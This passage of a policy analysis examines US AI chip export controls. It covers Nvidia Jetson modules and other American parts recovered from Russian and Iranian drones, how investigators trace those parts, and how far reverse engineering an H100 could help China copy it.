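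Running the finished model is much easier than training it. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to 4 bits, with some loss of quality, it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. A Chinese-made chip can run it too. Controls on AI chips therefore do little to stop a military from using existing models, and mainly affect who can train new ones.

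The November threshold offers only partial protection here. DeepSeek has reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800-hours. A customer renting 758 H200s, the largest number below the threshold, could use that many chip-hours in about five months. This calculation leaves out failed experiments and earlier research, and the leading models of 2026 need far more computing. But a Chinese developer could still train a model useful to a military laboratory while staying under the limit.

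### What would implicate the company

A military document may name DeepSeek or Alibaba whether or not the company helped the PLA. A tender that asks for a published model is evidence of the unit's plans, but the developer may not know about it. A contract for the developer to install the model, adapt it to military data or train the unit's staff would be evidence of direct support. Mentions of Alibaba are especially ambiguous because the company also runs a large cloud business. They could refer to a free download of Qwen or to a paid service on Alibaba's servers, and only the paid service would make the unit a customer. Alibaba's place on the Pentagon's list doesn't settle which of these happened.

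Nvidia denies that the PLA depends on its products. A spokesperson told The Wire China that Chinese-made chips could meet all of the military's needs "with millions to spare". This is plausible for running models and for many simulations, but less so for training large models, since Chinese companies are spending heavily to rent American chips abroad. SemiAnalysis expects the largest of them to double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, told Rogelberg, "It's still the best thing they can get their hands on."

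Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between renting a chip and owning one. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole. That fits the legal history, since BIS had known for 17 years that its controls did not cover rented computing.

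## Identifying US chips in Russian and Iranian weapons

Parts recovered from a drone's wreckage can prove military use, which a contract or rental agreement cannot. Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, where investigators have taken apart Russian drones and missiles since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Most of the American parts they find are cheap, ordinary electronics, and very few are AI hardware.

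### From a marking to a seller

Investigators begin with the markings on the part. These usually include the maker's logo and a part number, and often a date code and a lot code, which identifies the production batch. They send photographs to the maker and ask whether the part is genuine and which distributors received that batch. Each distributor can then identify its own customers, and investigators continue from buyer to buyer until they trace the part to Russia or someone stops responding.

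Many date codes have four digits, two for the year and two for the week. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes how Ukrainian military intelligence dated parts from a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone that came down near Kyiv on 12 August 2026. A diode with the markings of the American company Vishay had the code 2607, meaning the seventh week of 2026, or 9 to 15 February. The diode therefore took about six months at most to get from the factory into a drone over Ukraine.

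Twelve of the drone's nearly 100 foreign parts had readable dates. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. All twelve dates are later than 2022, when the United States and the EU restricted chip exports to Russia, so none of these parts can have come from a pre-war stockpile, although some of the undated parts might have.

Old date codes prove much less than recent ones. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* shows a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988 from a Russian 9M727 cruise missile, which Russia could have bought legally decades ago. Dishonest dealers also sometimes print newer dates on old chips. A single surprising date is weak evidence, but a dozen recent dates on parts from several makers are unlikely to all be wrong by chance. A part may also not come from its apparent maker. Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost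 Entirely Assembled from Western Components* reports that when investigators sent photographs of parts from a Geran-2 drone to their supposed makers, two companies, REMA Group and Diotec, replied that the parts were not theirs.

Even a genuine date code cannot show who broke the law. A maker may lawfully sell a chip to a distributor in Asia. The distributor may then sell it to a trading company that sends it to Russia. The trading company has probably violated US rules, but whether the others have depends largely on what they knew. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says that parts usually pass through "a chain of three or four intermediaries", according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026).

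Ordinary chips are especially hard to trace because they rarely have individual serial numbers, and a maker may divide one batch among many distributors. SIM cards are easier to trace because each has its own number, which a mobile operator can look up. Ukrainian investigators recovered eight Lithuanian SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025, and Yurchenko reports that the cards had been bought and activated in 2024. For chips, investigators often use customs data instead. *How Western Tech Entered Russia's Drone-Production Pipeline, Before and After the Invasion* (Kiyan and Bacic, 2025) uses trade records to trace Western parts to a Russian company in the drone industry.

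### What the surveys count

In August 2022, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline*, an influential survey of 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. The survey found at least 450 different foreign components, of which 317 appeared to come from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Analog Devices and Texas Instruments accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western parts.

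Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in the field, has identified more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian makers. The largest public collection is now War & Sanctions, a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) gives the database's most recent totals.

| War & Sanctions database | Component records | Weapon entries | Records per weapon |
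|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 4,876 | 170 | 28.7 |
| August 2026 | 5,816 | 202 | 28.8 |
| November 2026 | 6,377 | 214 | 29.8 |

The number of records has grown by almost a third in 17 months, mainly because investigators have taken apart more kinds of weapons. The average number of records per weapon has barely changed, so the growth does not show that Russia is importing more. The totals cannot be compared directly with RUSI's, because RUSI counted a component once even if it appeared in several weapons.

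The American share of foreign parts varies widely between drones. YAC News reports that 76 of the 98 foreign parts in the Geran-4 came from US companies, as did 81 of the 115 in a Geran-5, another jet-powered model. But by May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics in the older, propeller-driven Geran-2. Russia seems able to replace many American parts with Chinese ones, given time to rework a design.

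The parts in Russia's Geran-5 drone are typical of what investigators find. Militarnyi's *Study Finds Russian Geran-5 Drone Relies on American and German Components* lists an amplifier, a signal processor, a voltage regulator and a transceiver that lets electronic units exchange messages, all from Texas Instruments. It also lists a clock oscillator from CTS, which keeps the circuits in time. Such chips help a drone fly and navigate, but they are not used to train AI models, and similar ones are found in cars, factory machines and microwave ovens. Headlines about "US chips" in Russian missiles usually refer to parts like these.

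### Jetson modules

The AI hardware in Russian weapons comes mostly from Nvidia's Jetson family. A Jetson is a small computer that runs trained AI models on a robot or camera, without a connection to a data centre. Jackson found nine Nvidia records among the 6,377 in War & Sanctions, or about one in 700. Each record describes a component in a type of weapon, so nine records could represent a handful of modules or many thousands.

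The best-documented cases are as follows.

| Weapon | Nvidia hardware | Reported function |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 attack drone | Jetson module | Finding and tracking objects in images |
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin inside a Chinese mini-computer | Navigation by camera, finding targets |
| Shahed-136 MS001 attack drone | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | Processing video, possibly finding targets |
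| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin | Choosing the final target |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | Unconfirmed, possibly guidance near the target |

The V2U needs such a computer because Ukrainian jamming can disable its only satellite-navigation module. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the drone probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. The Jetson can do this on board, so the drone can keep flying without a satellite or radio signal.

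In June 2025 Ukrainian investigators took apart the MS001, a new version of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that it contained an Nvidia Jetson computer and an infrared camera. The official database entry, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (War & Sanctions, 2025), identifies the computer as a developer kit, the version Nvidia sells to students and engineers for building prototypes.

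Nvidia rates the current version of this kit at 67 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the export rules, is therefore at most:

67 × 8 = 536

Based on Nvidia's figure, the kit's score is about a ninth of the 4,800 limit for AI chips. That figure assumes that the processor can skip many zeros in a calculation, and without this shortcut the score is about half as high. It would take 30 to 60 kits to match the computing speed of one H100. One kit can still recognise vehicles in live video, and it costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*.

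The evidence that the weapons contain these modules is stronger than the evidence of what the modules do. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. To establish its function, investigators would need to recover the software or trace the module's connections to the camera and steering.

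The module's model also helps to date it, even if its date code is unreadable. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the module as an Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia released that model in 2023, a year after leaving Russia, so it cannot have sold this module to a Russian customer before sanctions.

The Molniya drones provide the strongest public evidence that a Jetson affected an attack. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that Ukrainian officials had linked one of the drones to a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians on 6 July. Investigators who examined recovered drones concluded that they had made the final targeting decision without human approval. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*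 (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Jackson notes that the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence against the report but withheld a rating, partly because Russian forces had not confirmed it.

### Russian supply routes

Jetsons reach Russia both as separate products and inside other companies' equipment. The V2U's module was in a Leetop A203, a small Chinese computer, so the Russian buyer may never have dealt with an Nvidia distributor. Jackson also cites a July 2024 Reuters report, based on C4ADS's customs data, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia from sellers in Hong Kong between August and December 2023, including the Jetson TX2, an older model. The total covers all Nvidia products, but a tenth of it would have bought about 7,000 modules at $249 each.

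Trade data can provide evidence about AI servers, which wreckage can't because the servers stay in data centres. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. The model holds eight AI accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, so the servers would have contained almost 8,900 if all were fully equipped. The average price of about $270,000 per server is fairly close to the $227,000 that smugglers agreed to pay in the Zheng case, which makes it more likely that these were AI servers.

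If the servers held H100s, they had more computing power than 260,000 Jetson kits. The buyers were Russian trading companies, and there is no public evidence of who used the servers. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so a sale that violates US re-export rules may be legal there. The servers probably reached the "received" step on the ladder of proof. The Jetsons went further and ended up in weapons, but they had a tiny fraction of the servers' computing power.

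### Iran

Public evidence about Iran comes largely from the drones it supplied to Russia. FlightGlobal reported that a team from Conflict Armament Research spent four days in Ukraine in November 2022 examining Iranian-made Shahed-131, Shahed-136 and Mohajer-6 drones and found American components in them. StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* puts the American share of the parts in Shaheds at 82 per cent in 2022 and 57 per cent in 2024.

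The later figure may mostly reflect Russian purchasing, because Russia was building its own Shaheds by July 2023, when Conflict Armament Research documented two of them. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Iran found it harder to buy American parts. Similarly, the Iranian parts in the MS001 are poor evidence that Iran supplied its Jetson, which Russia could have added.

A Ukrainian government report on the Shahed used customs information to identify Iran's supply routes. Almost all the imports came from Turkey, India, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Costa Rica, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iranian drones used by Russia in attacks on Ukraine*. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) describes how Iran evades sanctions through East Asian markets.

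The US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 must have left much more Iranian wreckage. Nobody appears to have published an inventory of it comparable to Ukraine's, or publicly documented a data-centre AI chip in Iranian military use. The evidence on Iran therefore consists of ordinary components, most of them from before the war.

### The makers, the courts and Congress

Companies usually reply that they obey the law and don't know how their parts got into the weapons. Vishay told Yurchenko that it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, and the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics said it no longer operated there. Neither explained the parts in the Geran-4, and CTS did not reply. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, an Nvidia spokesperson called the modules "consumer-grade products" and promised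 to cut off any distributor that violated export controls. After the Monochrome discovery, Nvidia pointed out that resellers offer used Jetsons.

These replies are plausible, but they don't settle whether the company ignored warning signs, such as a small distributor whose orders suddenly multiplied after February 2022.

In December 2025, lawyers for Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. They argued that the companies knew or should have known that their customers were supplying Russia. One suit concerned an attack with Iranian drones, and the others concerned Russian Kh-101 and Iskander missiles, according to Briefly's *Intel and AMD sued for chips in Russian missiles*.

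At a hearing in May 2026, a lawyer for Texas Instruments argued that "the mere existence of the chips is not enough to maintain causation", as Curriden (2026) reports in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. He said the plaintiffs had to show that the companies' chips were in the particular missiles at issue and had got there through misconduct. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that export law requires sellers to know their customers and look for red flags.

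Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July. Curriden reports that the judge found the plaintiffs had failed to show that the companies' conduct caused the injuries. He also rejected the argument that federal law blocked such claims, which leaves room for a suit with better evidence. He ruled on the complaint alone, and no jury heard evidence about how the chips reached Russia, so the ruling does not establish that the companies' controls were adequate.

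The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and Analog Devices about export controls in September 2024, and its staff criticised the companies for doing too little to check their distributors. Texas Instruments testified that it strongly opposed the use of its chips in Russian military equipment. The subcommittee cannot penalise companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can. YAC News counts only six corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, worth $5.6 million in total.

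### Why small modules are harder to control

A thousand Jetson kits cost $249,000, about as much as one smuggled AI server, and could equip a thousand drones. They would fit in a few suitcases, and a buyer could order them in small lots from many shops without attracting attention.

The checks that work for data-centre chips are of little use for Jetsons. An investigator can check whether a supposed cloud company has enough electricity for 2,000 servers, but a Jetson draws less power than many light bulbs, and a school or a robotics firm has a good reason to own several. Sellers can ship Jetsons to most countries without a licence because the chips fall below the performance limit. Lowering the limit far enough to include them would also cover ordinary gaming cards and many laptops.

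Unlike diodes and oscillators, each Jetson module has a serial number, which Nvidia may be able to trace if it survives the crash. If investigators traced several modules from different drones to the same shop, they would have a strong reason to investigate that shop. For a second-hand module, the records may lead only to an earlier owner, such as a student who sold it online.

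## Judging what reverse engineering can yield

A military needs very few American chips to take apart and learn how they work. A dozen H200s would cost about $740,000 at the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid, and burnt-out chips from a data centre would be almost as useful. Export controls can slow the building of large clusters in China, but they can't keep a determined laboratory from getting samples. The samples' usefulness depends on how much engineers can learn from a finished chip and what they could make with that knowledge.

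### From the package to the wiring list

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. The papers generally describe five stages:

1. Technicians dissolve the package with acid or mill off its lid to expose the die. They often cut one die straight through to see what its layers consist of. On other samples they then strip the layers one by one, by etching, polishing or firing ions at the surface.
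2. They image each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across it.
3. Software joins the overlapping images of a layer into a mosaic, then lines up the mosaics so that the wires in one layer meet the connections in the next.
4. Image-recognition software marks the wires, the transistors and the vertical connections between layers.
5. Software follows the connections and produces a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the wires that join them.

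A netlist alone does not explain how a chip works. It has no labels, and researchers call it a "sea of gates". Analysts have to group the gates into modules, work out what each module computes, reconstruct the order of operations and interpret the result. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, call this the functional part of the work. Unlike the physical part, it follows no fixed sequence, because each chip needs a different approach. Karadağ and colleagues found that most research covers the early steps, and that experts still do the final interpretation by hand.

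The published work also mostly covers chips much older than the ones at issue here. Of the 40 papers that name a chip generation, most deal with technology introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four deal with FinFETs, the transistors with upright fins that the industry adopted around 2012 and that the H100 uses. The reviewers tried to reproduce results from the papers that shared tools or data, and succeeded for seven.

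State laboratories, including Chinese military ones, can probably do more than the reviewed papers show. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, and government agencies and defence contractors, which do much of the practical work, have little reason to publish their best methods.

### What microscopes and X-rays can resolve

The wires on a modern chip are very fine. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis published a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that it was the first chip examined in SemiAnalysis's new laboratory. The chip's tightest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, so a wire and the gap beside it are each about 16 nanometres wide. The tightest wires on an H100 are slightly finer.

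Electron microscopes can easily resolve such wires. An ordinary single-beam instrument can record pixels of 0.7 to 1 nanometre, according to *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis*. But it images only the surface, so technicians have to destroy each layer to reach the next, and a mistake can ruin the sample.

X-rays produce less sharp images than electrons, but they pass through the chip and can therefore image an intact die in three dimensions (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, 2025). Resolution has improved quickly. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes 2,000 scans of a 16-nanometre-generation chip that resolved details down to about 27 nanometres. A year later, a team in Switzerland reached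 a record 4 nanometres on a commercial 7-nanometre-generation chip, as the Paul Scherrer Institute announced in *New X-ray world record* (2024).

Both results needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. The 4-nanometre image took 40 hours of data collection, which could in theory fall to one hour, according to Fattaruso in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. At the team's rate of about 14,000 resolution elements a second, 40 hours covers a cube roughly 5 micrometres wide. Covering an H100 die would take more than 30 million such cubes. Even at one hour each, scanning them all would take over 3,000 years, so X-rays at this resolution are useful for checking a small region but not for mapping a whole processor.

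X-ray machines that fit in an ordinary laboratory have much coarser resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a laboratory instrument that can image features of 160 nanometres, while commercial tools typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Both are too coarse to image transistors but fine enough for packaging, where the solder bumps between a die and its neighbours are typically tens of micrometres wide.

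### The scale of an H100

The H100 die measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors. At 5 nanometres per pixel, each pixel covers 25 square nanometres:

pixels per layer = 814 trillion square nanometres ÷ 25 ≈ 33 trillion

The fastest microscopes for this job use many electron beams at once. ZEISS, the German company that makes them, says they can image one square millimetre at 4-nanometre pixels in less than two minutes, or about 520 million pixels a second. The table applies that speed to the H100. Nvidia doesn't publish the number of layers to image, so the table assumes 30, counting the wiring, the vertical connections and the transistors.

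| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data per layer | 33 trillion pixels at one byte each | 33 terabytes |
| Imaging time per layer | 33 trillion ÷ 520 million per second | about 17 hours |
| Data for the whole die | 30 × 33 terabytes | about 1 petabyte |
| Imaging time for the whole die | 30 × 17 hours | about three weeks |
| The same with a single beam | 100 to 1,000 times slower | 6 to 60 years |

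The last row uses the speed ratio in *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis*. It explains why *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) said that imaging objects such as brains or computer chips could take longer than a human lifetime. With many beams, imaging time is no longer a serious obstacle for a state laboratory, and a petabyte of data fits in a rack of ordinary disks.

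Three weeks is still optimistic because it leaves out the time needed to prepare samples, repeat bad scans and move between areas. Five-nanometre pixels put only about three pixels across the narrowest wires, and halving the pixel size would quadruple the data and extend the imaging to three months. The multi-beam microscope in *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis* also records only secondary electrons, which mostly show surface shape. Karadağ and colleagues report that analysts prefer backscattered electrons for metal layers, since these separate metal from insulation more clearly. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* reported in 2019 that software could process multi-beam images for reverse engineering, but the tests were only preliminary.

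Errors are a harder problem than speed. Technicians must strip a die almost three centimetres across so evenly that no part of a layer is lost before the rest is exposed. A speck of dust can hide a connection, and two wires that blur together become a false short circuit in the netlist. If the software misread one transistor in a million, the H100 netlist would contain 80,000 mistakes. Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, and that most methods for analysing netlists assume the netlist has no errors.

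The H100 repeats its basic processing unit 144 times, so analysts could decode one unit carefully and use the others to catch errors. Its on-chip memory is also repetitive. Analysts would therefore have to decode far fewer than 80 billion transistors from scratch, but these would include the irregular control circuits, which are the hardest to interpret.

### What an analyst can learn from the chip

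Much useful information doesn't require a netlist. A photograph of the die shows its floor plan, and a single cut through it shows the materials and dimensions of its layers. In the Kirin teardown, SemiAnalysis measured the shape of the transistor fins, the area of a memory cell (0.0463 square micrometres) and the density of the logic (113.4 million transistors per square millimetre), according to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). It also found evidence of how the chip was made. The narrowest wires are too close together for SMIC's older lithography machines to print with double patterning, so SMIC must have used quadruple patterning, which forms fine patterns in more steps. The sloping walls of the wiring trenches show that this reduced precision.

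| Subject | What an analyst can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | The number, size and position of the processing units | The alternatives that the designers tried and rejected |
| On-chip memory | Its capacity, cell design and layout | How to make such cells reliably |
| Circuits | Part or all of the netlist, and possible weaknesses | The original design code and the test programs |
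| Packaging | Materials, dimensions and connections | Bonding temperatures, alignment methods and failure rates |
| Manufacturing | Layer thicknesses, feature sizes and some of the methods | The full recipe, the machine settings and the yield |
| Software | Which functions the hardware supports | The compilers and program libraries that use it well |

Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, is especially hard to infer because a customer sees only the dies that passed testing. The manufacturing recipe is nearly as hard to infer because a foundry puts a wafer through many hundreds of steps, and different temperatures, gases and timings can produce layers that look similar but have very different failure rates.

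A deal between two Chinese foundries supports this point. Huxiu reports that SMIC has licensed to Hua Hong the process used to make the Kirin and the process that preceded it. Hua Hong took the licence even though it could have bought the phone and cut up its processor. It may have done so partly for legal reasons, but a licence can also come with recipes, settings and help from SMIC's engineers.

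### A copy still needs a foundry

The usual argument against worrying about copies is that China is held back by manufacturing rather than design. A perfect netlist of the H100 would be little use without a factory that could make the chip. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) reports that Soviet officials ordered engineers to copy an early Texas Instruments chip within three months, but mass production began only in 1969 because the engineers also had to build the manufacturing process.

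For the H100, we can put rough numbers on the difficulty. TSMC makes it with a process from its 5-nanometre family, which can pack in about 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's best process manages 113.4 million. If the whole design grew in proportion, the copy would need:

814 × 137.8 ÷ 113.4 ≈ 989 square millimetres

The largest area that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is 858 square millimetres. SMIC therefore couldn't make the copy as a single die. Engineers would have to split it in two or remove some of the processing units, and either change would make it a new design. (Dividing the H100's transistors by its area gives only 98 million per square millimetre, which seems to fit. But the foundries' figures describe tightly packed logic, and a real chip also contains parts that take up more room.)

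Even a design that fitted would need a new layout, because TSMC and SMIC have different rules for the size and spacing of circuits. The new layout would change how long signals take to cross the chip, so engineers would have to check that each still arrived at the right time.

Large dies also suffer more from defects. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

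For an 814-square-millimetre die, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 44 per cent, and 0.3 gives 9 per cent. These defect rates are illustrative, since SMIC doesn't publish its own. The calculation understates the usable yield of a chip like the H100, because Nvidia can switch off a few faulty processing units and still sell the chip, and a copier could do the same. But having a netlist would not reduce the number of defects.

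Memory is a separate obstacle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have obtained 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but finished only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of high-bandwidth memory. A copied H100 would compete with Huawei's chips for the same memory and production lines, so it would add to China's computing power only if it made better use of them than Huawei's designs do.

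Huawei's use of foreign manufacturers is further evidence that the foundry matters more than the design. The company had its own AI chip design, yet TSMC made nearly three million dies for it in 2023 and 2024 in breach of US controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The House Select Committee on China, in *Moolenaar* (2025), also points to evidence that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea.

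However, the manufacturing gap has narrowed. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations described SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100. By October 2026, *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described Chinese technology as approaching the 5-nanometre class, although at great expense and with much lower yields and larger dies. Experts told Stokel-Walker that going much further was unlikely to be worthwhile. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that SMIC now matches the density of an older TSMC process but not the speed or efficiency of modern ones.

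Huxiu reports that one of the Kirin's large cores draws 4.5 watts, while an Apple efficiency core does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt. Apple's better design explains part of that difference, but Huxiu attributes the Kirin's limits on speed and power to manufacturing without EUV lithography.

### What a copier could still gain

Knowing the design could save time even if nobody makes an exact copy. Chip designers spend months on arrangements that turn out badly, and a netlist of a successful chip would show them which one worked. The benefit would grow as China's foundries improve. Huxiu describes a possible next SMIC process with the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which would roughly suit the H100's design. But the H100 came out in 2022, and a team that spent two years decoding it and two or three more adapting it would have a copy of a very old chip. Chinese engineers can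 also learn a good deal from Nvidia's patents and technical papers without reverse engineering a chip.

Packaging may be the better target for reverse engineering. A company that can't print finer transistors can join several dies together instead, and Huawei plans to stack logic circuits vertically to make up for SMIC's lower density. Packaging features are large enough to image with laboratory X-ray machines, so an analyst can see how Nvidia and TSMC connected the die to its memory. The analyst would still have to work out by trial and error how to bond the parts without cracking or misaligning them.

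Reverse engineering might also help make Chinese chips compatible with software written for Nvidia's. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* points out that Chinese developers built their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A Chinese chip that ran the same programs unchanged would spare them years of rewriting. But an engineer building one can learn more from the compilers and tools that Nvidia distributes than from pictures of transistors. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C achieves about 60 per cent of the H100's performance, although the two chips' specifications are closer than that. Software may account for some of the difference, and a netlist wouldn't include that software.

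Some US lawmakers think copying is a serious danger. After President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned that China would copy Nvidia's technology, mass-produce it and try to eliminate the company as a competitor. In a letter to the Commerce Department later that month, Moolenaar (2025) raised a different concern, that China might get millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities".

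The two warnings are hard to reconcile in the short run, because if the H200 is generations beyond what China can make, China can't soon mass-produce it. Republicans who defended the sales at a House hearing in January assumed the opposite of Moolenaar's first warning. They argued that China would come to rely on a chip it doesn't produce, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026).

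Moolenaar's first warning is more plausible over a decade. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing wants to buy American chips while building up its own design and manufacturing. China may well produce a rival to Nvidia this way. But selling the H200 would add little to the risk of copying, because smugglers had been bringing the H100, which has the same logic die, into China for years.

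### Studying a chip to attack it

A military may also examine a chip to find weaknesses in the systems that use it. Hepp and colleagues separate theft of a design from attacks on a device, which may aim to read its secrets, change its behaviour or stop it working. In their scoring system, the theft is complete once the analyst has the design information. Making copies to sell still requires a foundry, which an attacker doesn't need.

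The attacker may not need the whole netlist either. The circuits that handle security take up a small part of a processor, and at the speed ZEISS gives, one square millimetre of one layer takes less than two minutes to image. A flaw in the silicon would be present in every chip of the same model, including those in American data centres, and Nvidia couldn't always repair it with a software update. An attacker would still need a way to reach the target system, and for a server in a guarded building, ordinary software flaws are probably an easier way in.

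A government can also have defensive reasons to reverse engineer chips. In 2025 China accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025), which Nvidia denied. ZEISS advertises its multi-beam microscope for checking chips for such backdoors. If a Chinese laboratory is found taking Nvidia chips apart, that alone is therefore poor evidence of a plan to copy them. A request to measure the packaging would suggest an interest in manufacturing, while a request to analyse the security circuits would suggest either attack or defence.

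Ruling out a backdoor is harder than finding a weakness, because the analyst has to account for every circuit on the chip. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet properly verify chips of the current generation, so even a long examination of an Nvidia chip might not settle the accusation.

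## Checking the record of copied and stolen chip technology

A country that wants foreign chip technology can copy a sample, steal documents, hire people who know how the technology works, or have a foreign foundry make chips that its own factories can't. The best-known cases used different methods, and only one case involved the design of a US AI chip.

| Case | Method | What the copier or buyer obtained | US AI chip design? | Military role |
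|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copy of the SN-51, 1960s | Sample | Six simple logic chips | No | Suggested by the factory's name |
| Soviet Ryad computers, 1970s | Copied design | IBM's System/360 | No | Not shown |
| KGB collection, exposed in 1981 | Documents and spies | Many kinds of Western technology | No | Yes for weapons secrets, unclear for chips |
| Chinese EUV prototype, 2025 | Hired staff and salvaged parts | ASML's lithography technology | No | Not shown |
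| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Documents | Google's AI chip and supercomputer secrets | Yes | Not shown |
| Huawei trial, 2026 | Source code, photographs, measurements | Telecoms technology | No | Not shown |
| Huawei's dies from TSMC, 2023–24 | Foreign foundry | AI chip dies | No, Huawei's own design | Not shown |

### The Soviet copy of the SN-51

Boris Malin, a leading Soviet semiconductor expert, returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, examined it under a microscope and gave Malin and his colleagues three months to copy it "one-for-one". CPU Shack takes this account from Chris Miller's book *Chip War* and gives the dates of what followed.

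| Date | Texas Instruments | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| October 1961 | Announces the SN51 series | |
| 1962 | Starts mass production | The institute NII-35 starts organising pilot production |
| 1965 | | Pilot production is ready |
| 1967 | | A factory in Fryazino, near Moscow, starts its preparations |
| 1969 | | Factory production begins |

The copy entered production about seven years after the original. It was nearly obsolete by then, because several Soviet factories had mastered a more useful type of chip by 1970. Production still continued until 1991.

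Copying the circuit was easier than manufacturing the chip. The Soviet engineers took the cover off the chip, traced its transistors and resistors, examined the structure under a microscope and made working drawings. But the manufacturing process had more than 300 steps, and they had to learn all of them from scratch because, as with an H100, the finished chip did not show how it was made. A factory builds up a chip by repeatedly coating a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projecting a pattern onto it, and treating the exposed areas with heat or chemicals. The Soviet Union also lacked suitable equipment, so the 250 people on the project had to develop their own machines for washing, coating and oxidising wafers.

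The number of steps matters because small failure rates add up. If a failure at any step ruins the wafer, and failures are independent:

share of good wafers = (success rate per step)^300

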